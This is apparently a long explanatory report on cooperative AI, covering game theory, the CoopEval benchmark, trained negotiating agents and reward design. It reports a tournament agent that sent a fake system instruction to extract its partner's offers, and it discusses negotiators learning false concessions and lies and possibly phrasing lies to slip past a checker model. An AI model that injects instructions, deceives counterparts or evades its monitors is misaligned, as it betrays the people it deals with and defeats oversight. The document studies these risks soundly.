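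### Repetition with an uncertain end

Cooperation unravels from the last round backwards when both players know which round is the last. An uncertain end removes the starting point of that reasoning. Suppose each round has a probability *δ* of leading to another, and both players follow a strict rule: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for ever. With the payoffs used so far, a player who keeps cooperating expects

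2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*<sup>2</sup> + … = 2 / (1 − *δ*)

A player who defects now gets 3 at once and 1 in every later round:

3 + *δ* + *δ*<sup>2</sup> + … = 3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Cooperating is at least as good if 2 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*). Multiplying through by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, so cooperation holds when

*δ* ≥ (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 1/2

The numerator is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The denominator is the drop from the payoff for defecting to the payoff under punishment. Tit-for-tat has the same threshold. A player who defects once and then accepts one round of punishment gets 3 and then 0 instead of 2 and 2, so it gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if there is one.

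Punishment by a partner only works if the same partners are likely to meet again. When partners change every round, a visible record lets strangers punish a player with a bad history by refusing to cooperate.

### Mediators and contracts

A mediator is a third party that moves for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read in advance. In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone.

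| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Row delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating to the mediator earns Row as much as defecting if Column cooperates or defects, and 1 point more if Column also delegates. A selfish player therefore loses nothing by delegating instead of defecting. A player who always cooperates instead of delegating does badly, because the mediator defects against them.

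A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose both players sign one that requires anyone who defects to give the other player 1.5 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Row defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns Row half a point more than defecting, whatever Column does. Any payment above 1 point would work, because defecting gains a player only 1 point. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses this example with 3 subtracted from every payoff. It also explains that selfish players would sign the contract because they would both cooperate and get 2 points each, instead of both defecting and getting 1.

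Tewolde and colleagues point out that defection remains the dominant move if the players can only talk beforehand, if one of them publicly commits to a move first, or if a third party only recommends moves. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifting, which lets players give each other points during play, cannot change a game's equilibria. A contract works because it fixes the payments before anyone moves.

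### What the theory guarantees

In some one-shot games, another combination of moves would give every player strictly more than an equilibrium does. According to Theorem 1 in *CoopEval*, players in such a game can reach those higher payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they have a mediator or contracts. Repetition or a full record of conduct also makes this possible, provided another round is likely enough. In each case, the proof relies on a similar threat that if anyone deviates from the better moves, everyone will return to the original equilibrium.

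The theorem does not rule out the bad equilibria. In the mediator table, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player facing a defector gets 1 whether it defects or delegates. Likewise, a contract that needs every signature has no effect if one player refuses, so the other gains nothing by signing. The theorem also doesn't show how learners would find the good equilibrium, which Foerster and colleagues' naive learners failed to do.

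The guarantee is also weaker for some of the rules that Tewolde and colleagues tested. For the full record, the theorem requires an unlimited history that includes what partners' earlier partners did, but players in the experiments saw only the last three rounds. For repetition and records cut short in this way, they prove only an ordinary equilibrium, which may rest on threats that a player would not want to carry out.

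Christoffersen and colleagues obtain a stronger result for contracts. If one player proposes the contract, everyone can observe the full state of the game, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium yields the highest possible total payoff. But the gains are divided unfairly, because the proposer can set terms that leave the others no better off than they would be without a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer gets 3 points and its partner gets 1. Letting several players propose does not solve this problem, because the equilibria may then fall short of the highest total payoff.

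### Six models under each set of rules

*CoopEval* is a benchmark, so it measures prompted models and trains none. Its four main games are the prisoner's dilemma above and three others:

- In the public-goods game, each of three players keeps 1 point or contributes it. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and shares the result equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.
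- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they match, each earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns its price plus 2 and the other earns the same price minus 2. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, which leads both down to 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. A partner who keeps everything from a trusting investor gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

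The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Tewolde and colleagues ran every match-up three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They replaced the names of games and moves with neutral labels, but Gemini still identified the prisoner's dilemma in a transcript included in the paper.

The researchers set *δ* at 0.8 for repetition and records. By the formula above, cooperation needs a *δ* of at least 1/2 in the prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game, 1/4 in the traveler's dilemma, and 5/8 for the tempted partner in the trust game, so the incentive was strong enough in all four. The table gives average points per player in each game. The average score puts all four games on the same scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives that score after a simulated selection process, described below.

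| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | |
| All cooperate | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | |
| No added rule | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Short record | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 0.321 | not computed |
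| Full record | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 0.227 | not computed |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without an added rule, the newer models almost always defected, usually in every game. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time, though it kept its money in about 80 per cent of public-goods games. But the prompt told every model to maximise its own points, so the result is better evidence of how these models play for themselves than of how they would treat another agent while working on an ordinary task.

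The effect of repetition varied widely between games, which the average does not show. The models secured more than three quarters of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but only about a third in the other two. In those two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, which gave their partners a reason to punish them.

Cooperation fell sharply when partners varied. The short record showed a model what its current partner had recently done. The full record also showed what that partner's earlier partners had done, what their earlier partners had done, and so on. The models did worse with the full record, even though in theory the added information is important because it shows whether a past defection was an attack or a justified punishment.

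The models also used the records badly. In the record games, they cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no history. They usually punished defectors, defecting against them 80 to 100 per cent of the time. With the short record, the average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as *δ*, the chance of another round, rose from 0.7 to 0.9, even though a higher chance of future rounds should encourage cooperation. Tewolde suggests that the design may be partly responsible, since it gave the models no way to agree on what counts as good conduct. He warns against treating the ranking as a judgement of reputation in general.

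For mediators and contracts, each model drafted a proposal, the models voted, and everyone played under the winning proposal. This helped the weaker models, because one good draft was often enough for the whole group. In the public-goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen were less reliable at delegating to a mediator, even a well-designed one, which explains much of the contracts' lead.

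One player can do badly even when the group's average is high. Under contracts in the public-goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 available from full cooperation without payments. The figures varied widely between repeats. Since the group came close to full contribution, most of the gap between them probably came from the contract payments. In a training environment that rewarded only the group's total, this uneven split would not affect the reward.

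The ranking also depends on the kind of problem. As a check, Tewolde and colleagues included the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the difficulty is trusting the partner to choose it too. The models averaged 4.96 out of a possible 5 points with the short record and 4.33 with contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen struggled with contracts in that game, perhaps because the extra terms complicated a problem in which players needed only reassurance that their partner would cooperate.

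### What selection adds

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a market in which users switch to whichever model earns more, using replicator dynamics, a standard mathematical description of evolution. All six models start with equal shares of the population and stay the same throughout. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earn more than average against the current mix gain share, and those that earn less lose it.

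Without an added rule, selection drove out GPT-4o, the only model that regularly cooperated. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favoured models that cooperated with each other, and scores rose to almost 1. In the public-goods game with contracts, for example, Qwen began among the highest earners but fell to second from last as the partners it had profited from became rarer.

The simulation only selected among six finished models, some of which already reciprocated, so it is better evidence about which existing models would spread in a market than about what models would learn in training. Its result for repetition does not necessarily conflict with the training experiments in the previous section, where models playing repeated games gradually became greedy.

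The models in *CoopEval* also don't seem to cooperate out of concern for others. When GPT-5.2 classified their written reasoning, the most common reasons for cooperating were the model's own payoff and the search for an equilibrium. This is weak evidence because GPT-5.2 was one of the six players, but the result is consistent with the instruction to maximise points.

### Agents trained with contracts and mediators

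Researchers trained agents under such rules before language models came to dominate the field. Christoffersen and colleagues used PPO to train groups of two, four and eight small networks. In Cleanup, one of their games, agents earn points by eating apples, but the apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river. Clearing waste earns no points, so selfish agents neglect it. The contract let the others give an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removed.

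In another game, an ambulance approaches a merge behind slower cars. It loses 100 points for every step of delay, while each car loses only 1. A car that gives way gets nothing for it unless the ambulance pays.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts earned the highest possible total reward at every group size, while agents trained separately or allowed only to give gifts ended up defecting. In Cleanup, ordinary training with contracts worked less well with four or eight agents. An agent can't judge a contract until it knows how everyone will behave under it, and early in training no agent behaves sensibly under any contract. The researchers therefore had agents first learn to play under randomly drawn contracts, then keep that behaviour fixed while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the complex games, this two-phase method almost always matched or beat a single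 controller trained to run all the agents.

The researchers wrote the form of every contract by hand and let the agents choose only the size of the payment, but language models can draft their own terms. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents bargained while navigating towards a goal. Their contracts ranged from formal agreements that compile into code to ordinary prose that somebody must interpret. The agents cooperated better with contracts they had negotiated themselves than with regular trading. Prose contracts are closer to how businesses deal with each other, but they bring back the problem of who decides whether a party has complied.

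*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trained a mediator along with the players. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time. Agents with a mediator delegated to it about 96 per cent of the time, and it learned to cooperate only when both players delegated.

In larger groups, a mediator that maximises its members' total payoff can give players a reason not to join. In a three-player public-goods game with a multiplier of 2, such a mediator contributes for its members as soon as two players join. The third player then does better by staying out, because it gets 4/3 as a free-rider and only 1 as a member. Ivanov and colleagues changed the mediator's training so that no player could gain by refusing to join. The mediator's best plan is then to contribute only three quarters of the time when just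 two players have joined, which reduces the free-rider's expected payoff to ¾ × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator contributed 77 per cent of the time in that case. With ten players, the original mediator scored 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the revised one scored 0.827.

A second constraint requires the mediator to leave each player at least as well off as it would be alone. In a game where the highest total required one player to give up its whole payoff, the original mediator imposed that sacrifice, and the player learned never to delegate. With the constraint added, both players delegated almost every time. A mediator in a training environment has to satisfy both constraints, or the agents will learn to avoid it.

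### What is left when enforcement stops

Strong rules can produce this much cooperation, but agents trained under them may learn only to obey enforcement. Tobias Baumann, Thore Graepel and John Shawe-Taylor tested this on a small scale in *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018). They trained players in three simple games alongside a planning agent that could add rewards and penalties. The players learned to cooperate, which they had failed to do without the planning agent. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planning agent off and continued training for another 4,000.

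In the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, one or both players went back to defecting. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which presents the same experiment, reports mutual cooperation rates of 0.48, 53.8 and 99.6 per cent in the three games after the switch-off. The highest figure must belong to the remaining game, where cooperation was stable without help.

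The extra incentives can be hard to see while they are working. In the prisoner's dilemma, the planning agent stopped paying for cooperation once the player cooperated reliably, because threatening a penalty required smaller payments. An observer would have seen hardly any payments and might have concluded that cooperation no longer needed incentives.

These players kept learning after the switch-off, whereas a company may freeze a model's weights before release. Freezing would stop the gradual return to defection, but a language model can also read the rules and adjust at once. Without any training, the models in *CoopEval* cooperated under a contract and defected in the same game when there was none. Training only with contracts could well strengthen that habit. None of the studies above trained a language model under contracts and then removed them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

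Training without enforcement has the opposite risk. Agents may become greedy, as Piche and colleagues' agents did. An agent that has learned to expect defection may refuse a good contract or never discover what a mediator offers.

Ivanov and colleagues would still build the incentives into the rules. They argue that training agents to share each other's rewards makes the setting more cooperative, but not the agents themselves. They give the example of self-driving cars, whose designers can choose the cars' rewards but not their users' rewards. Their argument is persuasive where someone, such as a marketplace operator, can enforce the rules, but not where nobody can.

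A sensible environment would therefore vary the rules from game to game. Some games would have enforceable contracts, some would have only repeated play or a record of past behavior, and some would begin with a contract that later fails. An agent could then learn to use whatever support for cooperation is available, including a partner's willingness to reciprocate. Christoffersen and colleagues' random contracts do this in part, but they varied only in the size of the payment. Even with this variety, an agent that cares only about its own points would not cooperate in a single anonymous encounter. It would need an inclination to cooperate, which would have to come from character training or a moral reward.

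## What can bargaining games teach?

A contract can hold two parties to a deal, but they must first agree on the terms. A party that can dictate the terms may keep all the gains, as the proposer could with the previous section's contracts.

A bargaining problem consists of the possible agreements, the value each party places on each one, and what each party gets if talks fail. Each party usually knows only its own values. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $70. Any price in between benefits both, but each has a reason to hide its limit, and if both exaggerate, they may miss the sale. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both limits are private and nobody can be sure a worthwhile trade exists, no voluntary trading rule can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Even good negotiators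 will therefore sometimes miss deals that would benefit both sides.

### Patience and alternatives

The standard model of haggling is the alternating-offers game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982. Two players take turns proposing how to split 100 points. A player who refuses an offer makes the next one, but a point in the next round is worth only *δ* points now. A patient player has a *δ* close to 1.

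Suppose both players have the same *δ*, and call the proposer's share *x*. A player who refuses becomes the proposer and can expect *x* in the next round, which is worth *δx* today. It will accept anything from *δx* upwards, so the proposer offers exactly that:

100 − *x* = *δx*, which gives *x* = 100 / (1 + *δ*)

With *δ* at 0.9, the proposer keeps 52.6 points and the other player accepts 47.4 at once. As *δ* approaches 1, the split approaches 50–50.

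If the players differ in patience, the first proposer gets 100(1 − *δ*<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − *δ*<sub>1</sub>*δ*<sub>2</sub>) points, where *δ*<sub>1</sub> is its own patience and *δ*<sub>2</sub> the other player's. A player with patience 0.9 facing one with 0.8 gets 71 points if it goes first and 64 if it goes second. The more patient player has the advantage because it loses less by refusing an offer and waiting.

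The option of a deal elsewhere can also change the split. In the two-player game with *δ* at 0.9, being able to leave and collect 40 points from somebody else makes no difference to the responder, because it already gets 47.4 by staying and would be foolish to carry out a threat to leave. If the option is worth 60, the proposer has to offer 60.

A competent negotiator should change its demands when its alternatives change. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators, including in six scenarios where one side had more power. The humans adapted smoothly to their situation, while the models opened at the extremes of the range of possible deals and held to fixed targets regardless of their leverage.

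### Three fair answers to one problem

Patience and alternatives explain what selfish players will settle for, but developers may also want an agent to seek a fair deal. Suppose two parties can agree on one of three deals, and both get nothing if talks fail. In each pair below, the first number is what the first party gets.

| Deal | Sum | Product | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | **7** | 6 | 1 |
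| (4, 2.5) | 6.5 | **10** | 2.5 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 9 | **3** |

The utilitarian rule picks the deal with the largest sum, (6, 1). The Nash rule, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get if talks failed, (4, 2.5). The egalitarian rule gives the worse-off party as much as possible and picks (3, 3). All three rules are impartial, since swapping the parties' names would not change how they rank deals.

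The deal a rule picks can depend on the units. If the second party counts its points in tenths, its payoffs become 10, 25 and 30. The last deal now has the largest sum, and the egalitarian rule picks the first, so these two rules have swapped choices even though the deals are the same. The Nash product still picks the middle deal. Dependence on units is a practical problem for AI training because the scale of an agent's reward is usually arbitrary. Two companies that wanted to maximise the sum of their agents' rewards would first have to agree on a common unit.

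A different weakness of the Nash rule is that it favours whoever has the better alternative to a deal. If the second party could get 2 points without a deal, it would refuse (6, 1). The products of the gains would be 4 × 0.5 = 2 for the middle deal and 3 × 1 = 3 for the last, so the Nash rule would now select the last deal, (3, 3).

### When fair agents fail to agree

Two agents can each learn to be fair and still fail to reach a deal. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "normative disagreement" for cases where developers separately train agents on incompatible principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. In the example above, one agent might insist on (6, 1) and the other on (3, 3), leaving both with zero.

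Their simplest test was a repeated game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two players each choose a concert and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1, which is the larger total. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, which is better for the worse-off player. Neither player can gain by choosing a different concert from its partner, so neither is tempted to defect. But if one player is committed to Bach and the other to Stravinsky, both get nothing.

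Stastny and colleagues trained small networks with LOLA and with a version of Lerer and Peysakhovich's reciprocating agent that could pursue any chosen measure of joint welfare. They then paired agents from separate training runs. These pairs usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and another game with one obvious cooperative outcome. In Bach or Stravinsky and a more complex game with unequal payoffs, the pairs did slightly worse than agents trained together if both agents had learned the same idea of fairness, and much worse if they had learned different ones. The LOLA agents had no fairness measure in their training, but separate runs still settled on different concerts in Bach or Stravinsky, so two companies could run into this problem even if they used identical code.

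In the more complex game, players collected coins, some of which they could take only together. Taking these shared coins produced the highest total but benefited one player more. The researchers scored each pair from 0, for failed cooperation, to 1, for the best outcome under either of two fairness measures. Pairs in which both players maximised the total scored 0.82, and pairs in which both tried to limit inequality scored 0.95. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 in one arrangement of roles and 0.92 when the roles were reversed, probably because different ideas of fairness clash only when each player's idea favours that player. In the reversed case, each player was probably willing to concede more than the other wanted.

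The agents also punished some moves that served a different fairness measure, mistaking them for defection. Stastny and colleagues therefore built an agent that accepts a set of fairness measures. If its partner is following another measure in the set, the agent picks again from the set at random. It punishes only behaviour that no measure in the set explains. Making one player in the worst pairing flexible in this way raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on the player.

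But a stubborn partner can exploit flexibility. An agent that accepts either measure ends up with the only one its partner will accept, so each developer has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope that others build flexible ones. Stastny and colleagues show that this trade-off is hard to escape. Suppose the first agent plays its part in an equilibrium that gives it 6 and the second agent 1, while the second plays its part in an equilibrium that gives each agent 3. The first agent can get no more than 3, because its strategy in the (3, 3) equilibrium is already a best response to what the second agent is playing. By the same reasoning, the second can get no more than 1. An agent that did better against many different partners would no longer be playing an equilibrium strategy, so some partner could exploit it.

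A developer can still limit how much an agent will concede. Stastny and colleagues give an example of two equilibria with payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second has a lower total, more inequality and a lower minimum, so no impartial rule would select it. An agent could accept any deal that some impartial rule selects and refuse the rest. A stubborn partner could still push the agent towards the fair deal the partner likes best, but no further.

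These experiments used small networks that had access to each other's rewards and could not communicate. Language models can discuss which principle to use, and Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents to do so. This might settle many disagreements, but a self-interested agent would learn to argue for whichever principle gave it the highest reward.

### What training has taught negotiators

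In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), one of the best-known early attempts to train negotiators that talk, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained small neural networks on several thousand human conversations about dividing books, hats and balls. Each network then practised against a copy of itself and was rewarded for the value of the items it obtained. When both copies kept learning, their messages drifted away from normal English because the reward did not depend on whether a person could understand them, so the researchers stopped updating one copy. The other also learned a trick familiar from human negotiation: asking for an item that was worthless to it, then giving that item up as if it were a concession.

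In 2018 Kris Cao and colleagues studied agents that began without a language. Selfish agents made good use of a channel for concrete proposals, but not of a channel for symbols with no fixed meaning. A selfish listener has little reason to trust a message that can be sent freely and may be false. Agents that shared their rewards did learn to use the symbols. Stastny and colleagues point out that this work did not test agents that had trained separately.

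Language models already know English, but that did not immediately make them good at finding joint gains. Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested six models in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* and found that cooperative bargaining games were the hardest for them. Even the strongest models sometimes lost to weaker ones.

Reinforcement learning can now make a model very good at getting more for itself. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on economic rewards that a program could check. The model went through four phases, from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion. On negotiations it had not seen in training, it captured more than twice the surplus that far larger models did, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning. Surplus means the gain from trade, such as the $30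 between the two limits in the bicycle example. The model also did well against hostile partners and against stronger ones it had not faced in training.

This is the best evidence here that bargaining skill can carry over to new partners. But every extra dollar the buyer saves on the price comes from the seller, so the headline result measures how well the agent claims value for itself. It doesn't show that the agent reaches worthwhile deals more often or leaves its partners willing to deal with it again. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trains sellers with reinforcement learning, and a seller's revenue would be an equally incomplete measure of cooperation.

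### What works between negotiating agents

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals, according to MIT Sloan (2026). *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a tournament, modelled on Axelrod's, that tested which negotiating styles succeed between agents. The 2026 version in the journal *PNAS* covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to the university's release on GlobeNewswire (2026). The results below come from the 2025 version, which covered about 120,000.

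In that version, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so both agents could gain if each conceded on the issues it cared about less. The researchers measured how much value each agent claimed, how much the pair created, how satisfied the other agent was and how quickly they finished. They used GPT-4.5 to rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

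Warm agents reached more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations they earned more points for themselves. In talks that ended in a deal, however, they earned less than colder agents, while dominant agents earned more. Warmth helped mainly by preventing talks from failing. An agent called The Art of the Deal had orders to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. Its partners often walked away, GlobeNewswire reports, so it struggled to claim value.

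Vaccaro and colleagues compare warmth with the niceness that Axelrod found in successful programs. The comparison is misleading, because Axelrod called a program nice if it never defected first, whereas the warm agents in this study had friendly and sympathetic instructions. An agent can have one trait without the other. Therapist 2.0, a successful agent, was told to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value" from the deal. The study was also correlational, so people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways.

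The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for each negotiation by working out its priorities, its limit and what the other side probably wanted. In the 2025 figures, it reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its partners' satisfaction. It also had safeguards to keep partners from extracting its plans. These helped against Inject+Voss, an agent that sent a fake system instruction asking its partner to list the partner's own offers from opening to final, and promised not to see the answer. Inject+Voss claimed more value than any other agent but came in the bottom 4 per cent for partner satisfaction. The tournament consisted of single encounters, so no partner could penalise it in a later negotiation.

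### When the model matters more than the manner

The tournament varied the instructions and kept the model fixed, while Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) varied both the instructions and the model in a market for real belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent then traded for each employee on a $100 budget, without consulting them. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

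Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bicycle for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

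The participants barely noticed the difference, rating Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the bundle of trades Opus had made and 11 preferred Haiku's. A user who cannot see what a better agent would have achieved has no obvious reason to complain, so user satisfaction would be a poor training signal for this kind of harm.

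Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, or on the price once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled test, found a similar pattern. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books after a five-minute chat with each person. Anthropic then re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The agents' main problem was that they knew too little about the people they represented. After the chat, an agent could correctly say which of two books its person preferred 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

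These results seem to conflict with the tournament, where an agent's manner mattered a lot. Part of the explanation is that the tournament used only one model, so it could not compare the effects of instructions and skill. The instructions also differed in strength. A typical aggressive request in Project Deal was to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", which is much milder than telling an agent that only winning matters.

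The tournament's results also imply that ruthless agents should do better in some markets. Suppose a warm agent closes 80 per cent of its deals and earns 50 points from each, while a ruthless one earns 60 points per deal but closes only half. The warm agent averages 40 points per negotiation and the ruthless one 30. If more tolerant partners let the ruthless agent close 70 per cent of its deals, it averages 42, slightly more than the warm agent. Agents trained with partners who never walk away would therefore learn that ruthlessness works.

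### Bargaining that creates value

Haggling over one price can teach an agent to claim value, but an agent learns to create value only if some deals are better for both sides than others. Suppose a tenant gains 8 points from an early moving date and 2 from a parking space, while the landlord gains 2 from refusing the early date and 8 from keeping the space. If they compromise halfway on both, each gets 5. If the tenant gets the date and the landlord keeps the space, each gets 8. To find this deal, they have to learn each other's priorities. But a tenant who reveals how much the date matters gives the landlord a chance to demand a lot in return for it. Researchers call this problem the negotiator's dilemma.

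*SidConArena* (2026) tests a richer version of this problem. Its agents trade resources that are worth more in combination, run converters that turn some resources into others, and compete for scarce long-term assets in sealed-bid auctions. They negotiate in free-form language, while the software checks their moves against the rules. Stronger models generally did better, both against copies of themselves and in mixed tournaments, but the agents were still far from reliable at economic decisions. The game is a benchmark, but it has the programmed rules and checkable outcomes that a training environment would need. *PieArena* (2026) has similar advantages on a smaller scale. It uses business-school negotiation cases with exact payoffs and ranks models by pairing them with one another. According to its title, leading models now negotiate at the level of MBA students.

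An agent also needs practice in both bargaining roles. In *GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games played in language, one model generally did badly in one role, ranking 11th out of 13. *GLEE* also considers a game in which two users each choose a model to represent them. In the bargaining games, the user in one role selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the user in the other selected Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are now old, but the structure of the game matters for training because a user's best choice of model depends on the role and on what the other user chooses. A single average score can therefore hide a serious weakness.

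The rules for making offers affect how much agents gain from negotiating. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, all agents used the same underlying policy for choosing moves, but only some could negotiate. Those agents won up to 2.49 times as often as the others under one set of negotiating rules and up to 1.56 times as often under another. If the rules make agreements hard to reach, training will give agents little incentive to learn to negotiate.

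### What the environment should contain

The agents' values should be private and change from game to game, or an agent could memorise good prices without learning to ask questions. Changing the values makes raw scores hard to compare, because a gain of 5 points may be excellent with one set of values and poor with another. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* therefore uses GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task.

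Both sides also need a real option to walk away, with a reward that varies. If failing to agree always gives zero reward and every deal gives more, an agent does better by accepting a terrible offer than by refusing it, and its partner learns to make terrible offers. A bonus for reaching agreement would make this worse. Some games should have no deal that is better for both sides than walking away, so that agents learn to end talks politely when there is nothing to gain.

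The same parties should often meet again, with no known last meeting, so that an agent that takes as much as it can from its partner faces the consequences later. But repetition can also hide normative disagreement. If two parties swap roles after every deal in the earlier example, always choosing (6, 1) gives each an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.25 from (4, 2.5) and 3 from (3, 3), so every impartial rule recommends (6, 1). Games that assign roles or values at random, as Trust-and-Split does, have the same symmetry. Some training games should therefore keep one party in the weaker position throughout, as a tenant or a small supplier often is, and pair agents that have learned different ideas of fairness.

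The hardest part is designing a reward that does not encourage deception. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* runs a competition that scores agents partly on how well they mislead their opponents. That may be useful for studying defences, but as a training reward it would directly teach agents to lie. The false concessions in *Deal or No Deal?* and the lies in Trust-and-Split showed that rewarding only an agent's own surplus can have the same effect, though less directly.

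One advantage of a simulated game over real negotiations is that the designer knows the private values and can check what agents say about them. If a lie gains an agent *g* points and the check catches it with probability *q*, the penalty must exceed *g* / *q* to make lying unprofitable. For example, a lie that gains 20 points and is caught half the time needs a penalty above 40 points. Checking free-form conversation usually requires another model, and an agent penalized this way may learn to word its lies so that the checker misses them.

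The designer also has to decide what counts as deception. Refusing to reveal one's limit is a normal part of bargaining, while inventing a rival offer is a lie. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic is asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the other side. Lawyers' practice could help designers decide which tactics to allow. But a penalty for false statements would do little to stop an agent like Therapist 2.0, which can win its partner's confidence and exploit what it learns without saying anything untrue.

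## Do public-goods games teach agents to contribute?

A bargainer can refuse to deal with a greedy partner, but contributors to a public good such as clean air can't stop others from benefiting. An agent can therefore free-ride, which means enjoying the good without contributing.

In the standard public-goods game, *N* players each start with *e* tokens. Player *i* contributes *c*<sub>i</sub> of them and keeps the rest. The game multiplies the pool by *α* and divides it equally, so the player's payoff is

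*e* − *c*<sub>i</sub> + *α*(*c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *c*<sub>N</sub>) / *N*

The multiplier *α* lies between 1 and *N*, so each contributed token is worth more than one token to the group but less than one to the player who contributed it. The table shows the payoffs for three players with one token each and a multiplier of 1.5.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each free-rider gets | Group total |
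|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | | 1 | 3 |

When a player stops contributing, that player always gains half a token and the group loses half a token. A learner that maximizes its own payoff will therefore learn to keep its token. *CoopEval* used these same numbers, and the models it prompted contributed almost nothing unless the game included a mechanism such as contracts.

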